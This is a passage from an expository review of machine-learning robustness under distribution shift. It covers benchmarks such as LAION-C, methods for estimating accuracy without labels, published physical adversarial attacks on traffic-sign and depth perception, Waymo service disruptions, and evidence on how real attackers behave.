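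Gaussian noise also weakened the relation on CIFAR-10, but fog did not. Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on normally distributed data, in which the relation depends on how a shift changes the variances and correlations of the input values.

Misleading clues in the training data can bend or reverse the linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve*, a 2023 paper discussed below, found a moon-shaped relation in such cases. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to recognise digits whose colour was a misleading clue. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower shifted accuracy when many were. The relation stayed positive if training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

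How a test set is built can also distort the relation. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and scores rise steeply with accuracy among more accurate models.

### Models trained on images and text from the web

OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 and trained it on pairs of images and text from the web. CLIP converts both into vectors and learns to place matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It therefore needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

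CLIP did much better on the established shifted test sets than networks trained on ImageNet. It may generalise better, or these tests may not be outside its training distribution, since the web already contains blurred photographs, sketches and compressed images. Effective robustness does not show which explanation is right, because it is calculated with ImageNet as the ordinary test and everything else as shifted, and that division does not hold for a model trained on the web.

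In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with text, contains images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. They also cite evidence that the collection overlaps with test sets of unusual styles. These findings make the second interpretation plausible, but they do not show how much of CLIP's advantage comes from such images.

### New distortions and a human baseline

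Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another image of a similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares lighter and darker.
- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with overlapping figures.
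- **Stickers** covers it with small patches of other images.

Each distortion in LAION-C has five intensity levels. The task is to choose among 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair. LAION-C differs from LAION-400M by about 70 on a standard measure of the difference between image collections, while ImageNet-C differs by about 40, so LAION-C's images are less like web data than ImageNet-C's.

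Nineteen students judged 600 images each. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so about six people judged each distortion. The "best person" column below therefore combines different people. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities.

| Distortion | EVA-G, the best of 58 vision models | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Best person | Average person |
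|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
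| Average of all six | 67.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

EVA-G's overall lead comes from the last three distortions. Stickers hide 66% to 92% of the object, depending on intensity, and Li and colleagues suspect that models identify some objects from the remaining background. EVA-G had also trained on photographs from ImageNet, the source of the undistorted pictures, and this training may have helped it use such clues. The models and the people tended to fail on different images, so similar accuracy did not mean they recognised objects in the same way.

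The results are still good evidence that large models can handle distortions they have probably never seen, which supports the view that they generalise. The results do not show how much of this ability comes from web data, because the large models also differ from ResNet-50 in size and design. The models also had room to improve. Training on distorted images raised one model's average accuracy from 57% to 88%, so the images contained enough information to classify most of them.

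### Misleading text and unusual scenes

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on three kinds of difficult image. The first were photographs containing misleading text, such as a picture of a cat with the label "dog". The second came from ImageNet-A, whose images people classify correctly about 90% of the time. The third were animal pictures made by an image generator. A search program varied words such as "foggy" and "stretching" in the generator's prompts to find pictures that a classifier got wrong.

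SigLIP2, a newer family of models trained on images and text, did best overall. CLIP models averaged 38% accuracy on the generated pictures. Versions of CLIP trained to resist small pixel changes had lower accuracy than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A (34%) and on photographs with misleading labels attached (32%). As in the tests by Taori and colleagues, robustness to artificial changes did not carry over to other difficult images. The images in all three tests were selected or constructed to cause errors, so these scores do not estimate accuracy in everyday use.

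### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labelling new data is often slow or expensive, so researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs. One method uses the model's confidence. Suppose the hospital's digit reader gets 95% of its ordinary test digits right, and 95% of all those digits receive a confidence above 0.8. If only 88% of the digits from a second hospital exceed 0.8, the method predicts 88% accuracy there.

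Another method estimates accuracy on shifted images by comparing the answers of several models. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes an earlier finding by Baek and colleagues that when networks' accuracy on shifted images follows a line against their accuracy on ordinary ones, the rate at which two networks agree follows the same line. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of ordinary images and 69.1% of shifted ones, and another pair on 93.3% and 84.1%. If the percentages are converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, both pairs drop by 0.5. A network that scores 97.7% on ordinary images should then score about 93.3% on shifted ones. But networks that rely on the same misleading clue can agree on wrong answers, which makes the estimate too high.

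*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, where 1 means a method ordered the models perfectly and a negative value means it tended to rank worse models higher. The last column gives the number of methods that scored above 0.7.

| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
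|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Portraits of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods worked best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. They often failed on groups for which the training data contained a misleading association. For example, most blond people in the training portraits were women, so networks confidently labelled blond men as not blond. A method with a perfect rank correlation would order models correctly but may still misestimate their accuracy.

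Newer methods have made modest progress. *ALSA* (2025), which works with a model's raw class scores, reports large improvements on some shifts between groups. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, such as CLIP, as a reference. Its method, FRAP, rescales the reference model's confidence to match that of the model under test, then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It estimates accuracy from how well the tested model's predictions match this average.

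Across 18 groups of test sets, FRAP's estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method. FRAP was the most accurate method on six of the groups. When random predictions replaced CLIP's, the average error rose only to 8.10 points. Much of FRAP's accuracy must therefore come from the tested model's own confidence, which can be misleading under a shift.

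### Predicting errors from a model's internal signals

Some methods predict whether a model's answer to a particular question is right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) did this with signals inside the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two limits. Researchers had already identified internal signals that carry the intermediate results of this comparison.

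Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Record the relevant signal while the model processes a new question.
2. Insert the signal into the model while it processes other questions that it normally answers correctly.
3. Check whether the model's answers change as they should if the signal carries the right intermediate result. If they do not, predict that the answer to the new question is wrong.

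Huang and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. When they changed the currency format in the price questions, the model's confidence scored at most 0.63 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.86. When they changed the language of the names in another task, which asks which person a sentence refers to, confidence scored 0.77 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.997. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested.

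Typing errors reduced the model's accuracy on the price questions from 96% to 80%. Confidence then predicted its errors with a score of 0.78, and two simpler methods that used the relevant signals scored 0.86 and 0.87. A method that used the model's internal state at the end of the question, without information about which signals mattered, scored 0.84, so identifying those signals helped only slightly here. The two methods that use the relevant signals also require researchers to work out how a model solves a task, which they have done for only a few tasks.

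### Which inputs fail, and whether the pattern will hold

A model's average accuracy on shifted data does not show which inputs it gets wrong. Two digit readers could both be right on 80% of a second hospital's forms, even if one makes scattered errors and the other fails on every form with a flat-topped 3. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), a face classifier had learned a misleading association with gender. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of the ones an automatic method flagged as likely errors.

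Correlations across models also do not show why a model fails. Taori and colleagues found that some models trained on more data had higher effective robustness, but others did not. The models also differed in design and training method, so identifying the cause requires an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

Success on one shift also does not guarantee success on another. Across 40 models, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models were in opposite orders on the two test sets.

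Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether language models' robustness on different shifted test sets rises and falls together during training. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using one of two datasets. At several points during training, they measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others. From the accuracy on each of the seven, they subtracted the accuracy predicted from performance on the training dataset, which gave a version of effective robustness for each shifted test.

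One study found no consistent pattern across shifted test sets. Results on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model tested scored 86.0% on a similar dataset but 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%. The study covers only one task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models might behave more consistently.

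## Failures observed in deployed systems

A deployed system combines a neural network with sensors, other software and often human operators, so it may fail when the network alone would not, or keep working when the network makes a mistake. Evidence about such systems comes from researchers' attacks on commercial products, incidents caused by unusual conditions rather than an attacker, and records of real attacks.

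### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker usually cannot edit the pixels a car's camera records, but can put stickers on a road sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers that resembled graffiti and made a classifier label a stop sign as a Speed Limit 45 sign.

The same stickers had to work from many distances and angles and in different light. The researchers therefore collected photographs xᵢ of signs under varied conditions, added artificially cropped, brightened and distorted versions, and looked for the one pattern δ that minimised

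λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[ L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ].

The last term is the classifier's average loss for the attacker's chosen label y*, so lowering it makes that label more likely across the photographs. The function Tᵢ moves and turns the pattern to fit the sign in photograph i. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the pattern on the sign. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. To place the mask, the researchers first let the pattern cover the whole sign and noted where the changes were strongest.

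The stickers made the first classifier output the chosen label in all laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. Against a second classifier, they succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of video frames.

Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves and had full access to the one they attacked. The classifiers also labelled cropped pictures of signs, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. The experiment showed that adversarial examples can remain effective despite printing, distance and movement, but it did not test a deployed system.

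### Attacks on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. This single result could not show how many other cars were vulnerable. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States.

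Researchers used stickers to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from cars that recognise traffic signs. Since the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers against two public models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They reproduced three published methods, including RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, and the researchers tried each one three times.

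| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful combinations worked all three times. Both hid the stop sign, but not the speed-limit sign, from the same car. FTE, which had transferred best in its original paper, never worked. Success against research models therefore poorly predicted success against products.

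Three failures are weak evidence about any one combination, because an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row 5% of the time. Together, the 84 failed attempts are much stronger evidence that most of these attacks rarely work. However, Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 mph for safety, which may have given the cars extra chances to recognise the signs. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph.

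Part of the explanation may lie outside the network, in the car's memory of signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, but needs to succeed only once to create a false sign.

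Suppose a car remembers any sign it recognises and has ten independent chances to recognise each one. Stickers that hide a sign with 90% probability on each chance would hide it on all ten only 35% of the time. A fake sign that fools the car with 10% probability on each chance would fool it at least once in 65% of approaches. Real chances are not independent, because successive video frames resemble each other, but a hiding attack must still succeed every time, while a fake sign needs to succeed only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

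Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' networks and the public models probably mattered too.

### Light, lidar and distance

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews many ways besides stickers to cause errors in a car's perception system. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier labeled it as 80 km/h. Another group made patches that reflect a car's headlights at night and are inconspicuous by day. Marks that looked like dirt on the road caused a lane-keeping system to steer left. Detectors that use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, misclassified 3D-printed objects as vehicles. Some of the experiments in the review used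 a simulator or a scale model, and the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that their findings may not carry over to cars on sale.

Distance estimates from cameras have a weakness that does not depend on neural networks. A stereo system compares pictures from two cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different positions in the two pictures, and its distance is

Z = f·B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.5 metres, a shift of 25 pixels means that the object is 20 metres away. The system finds the shift by matching each part of one picture to the most similar part of the other. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 35 or 15 pixels matches almost as well as the correct one. The first would put the object at 14 metres and the second at 33.

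*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system measured part of it as closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi notes that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

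The announcement gives neither the size of the errors nor how often they occurred. According to the announcement, a small, well-placed pattern is enough to cause them, but simple repetition does not always work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a plain repeated pattern at 7 metres produced a distance estimate of 7.1 metres.

The Florida team changed conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid false matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. These changes address the cause of the error instead of adding examples of it to the training data. Attackers who know about the changes might still find other patterns, as happened with many earlier defences.

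Damage to a camera can have a similar effect. The researchers behind *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) put a carefully designed scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The scratch produced a streak of light, and in that area the camera reported a surface about 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away. The clean second lens did not prevent the error. The researchers also tested three defences against such scratches:

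- Removing the glare reduced the error, but risked removing real parts of the scene.
- General image enhancement left some of the error and could make it worse.
- Adversarial training failed once the researchers redesigned the scratch against the newly trained model.

They suggest inspecting the lens itself instead of trying to correct the distance estimate.

### A power cut, roadworks and floods

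On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that driverless Waymo taxis blocked streets. Some stopped before an intersection with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of one, so drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributes the delays mainly to a backlog of confirmation requests. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and the requests arrived faster than the company could answer them. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over, and later began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they would request confirmation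 less often.

If a team can answer 100 requests a minute from cars and 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one has to wait six minutes. Testing cars at single dark intersections would not reveal this problem, because each car could behave as designed. This outage was unusual because so many traffic lights failed at once. Waymo says the same procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

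The backlog plausibly explains why cars waited at the edge of an intersection. It explains less well why cars stopped in the middle, unless they sent their confirmation requests after starting to cross.

Waymo cars also contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the city. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car that blocked a flooded intersection and another disabled elsewhere, although Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance.

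In a more serious case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo in November 2026 to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order is good evidence that the regulator considered the danger serious, but it does not show how often the cars failed.

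Medical networks face a comparable change when they move to a new hospital. Some of the tumour detectors that Miller and colleagues tested did no better than chance in a new hospital. Those were research models, but the same failure in clinical use could be harder to notice than a car stalled on a public street, because a missed tumour may come to light only months later, if someone checks the diagnosis.

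### Failure rates and causes

Incident reports can show that a failure happened and what harm it caused, but they seldom show how likely it was. Waymo published the number of dark intersections its cars crossed successfully, but not the number where they got stuck. The failure rate would be about 1% if they got stuck at 70 intersections and about 9% if they got stuck at 700.

Even a complete count of failures across all driving could hide a high failure rate in rare conditions. Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. Suppose that its cars fail once per million miles on ordinary days and once per thousand miles during power cuts, and that 1,000 of 100 million miles are driven during power cuts. The company would record about 100 ordinary failures and one during a power cut. The overall failure rate would be only about 1% higher than if power cuts had no effect,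 although they made failure 1,000 times more likely per mile.

It is also hard to tell which component failed. Gupta and Passerone argue that cars need robust vision systems, citing a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian in Arizona. But a crash can also result from poor planning, late braking or an inattentive human supervisor. Without a record of what the network detected and how the rest of the car responded, a crash is weak evidence about the network.

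### What real attackers do

Spammers misspelled words and padded messages long before anyone used gradients to compute adversarial examples. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that attackers have since changed their methods. They found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

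Researchers examined a commercial detector of phishing sites, web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small part of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades but still worked against a modern neural network.

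This sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would not have included an attack good enough to make the detector confidently accept a page. The incident database is also limited, because victims may not notice a successful attack or know how the attacker designed it. The researchers write that they cannot yet prove that real attackers do not compute gradients.

We have practical reasons to expect attackers to use simpler methods than adversarial examples. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, and the first ones block attempts to send large numbers of test messages. Few messages reach the deep-learning layer, and attackers don't see the result immediately. They therefore have to get past all the layers and learn little from each attempt.

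Attackers can also use skill in place of computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries doesn't reflect the human time an attack takes. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that research often studies models in isolation, although in practice they are part of larger systems.

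Some attacks that the literature calls "real-world" were also tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some of these cases, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to. Like the tests on commercial cars, such cases are evidence of vulnerability, but they should not be counted as crimes or as signs of what criminals prefer.

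Little had changed by May 2026, at least for software that detects intrusions into computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It attributes this to Apruzzese and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that outsiders normally cannot see the detector's gradients or send it test queries, and that the detector's input measurements depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. Changing network traffic blindly, without knowledge of the model, takes almost no effort. Apruzzese and colleagues report that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples, because the attackers they face use simple tactics.
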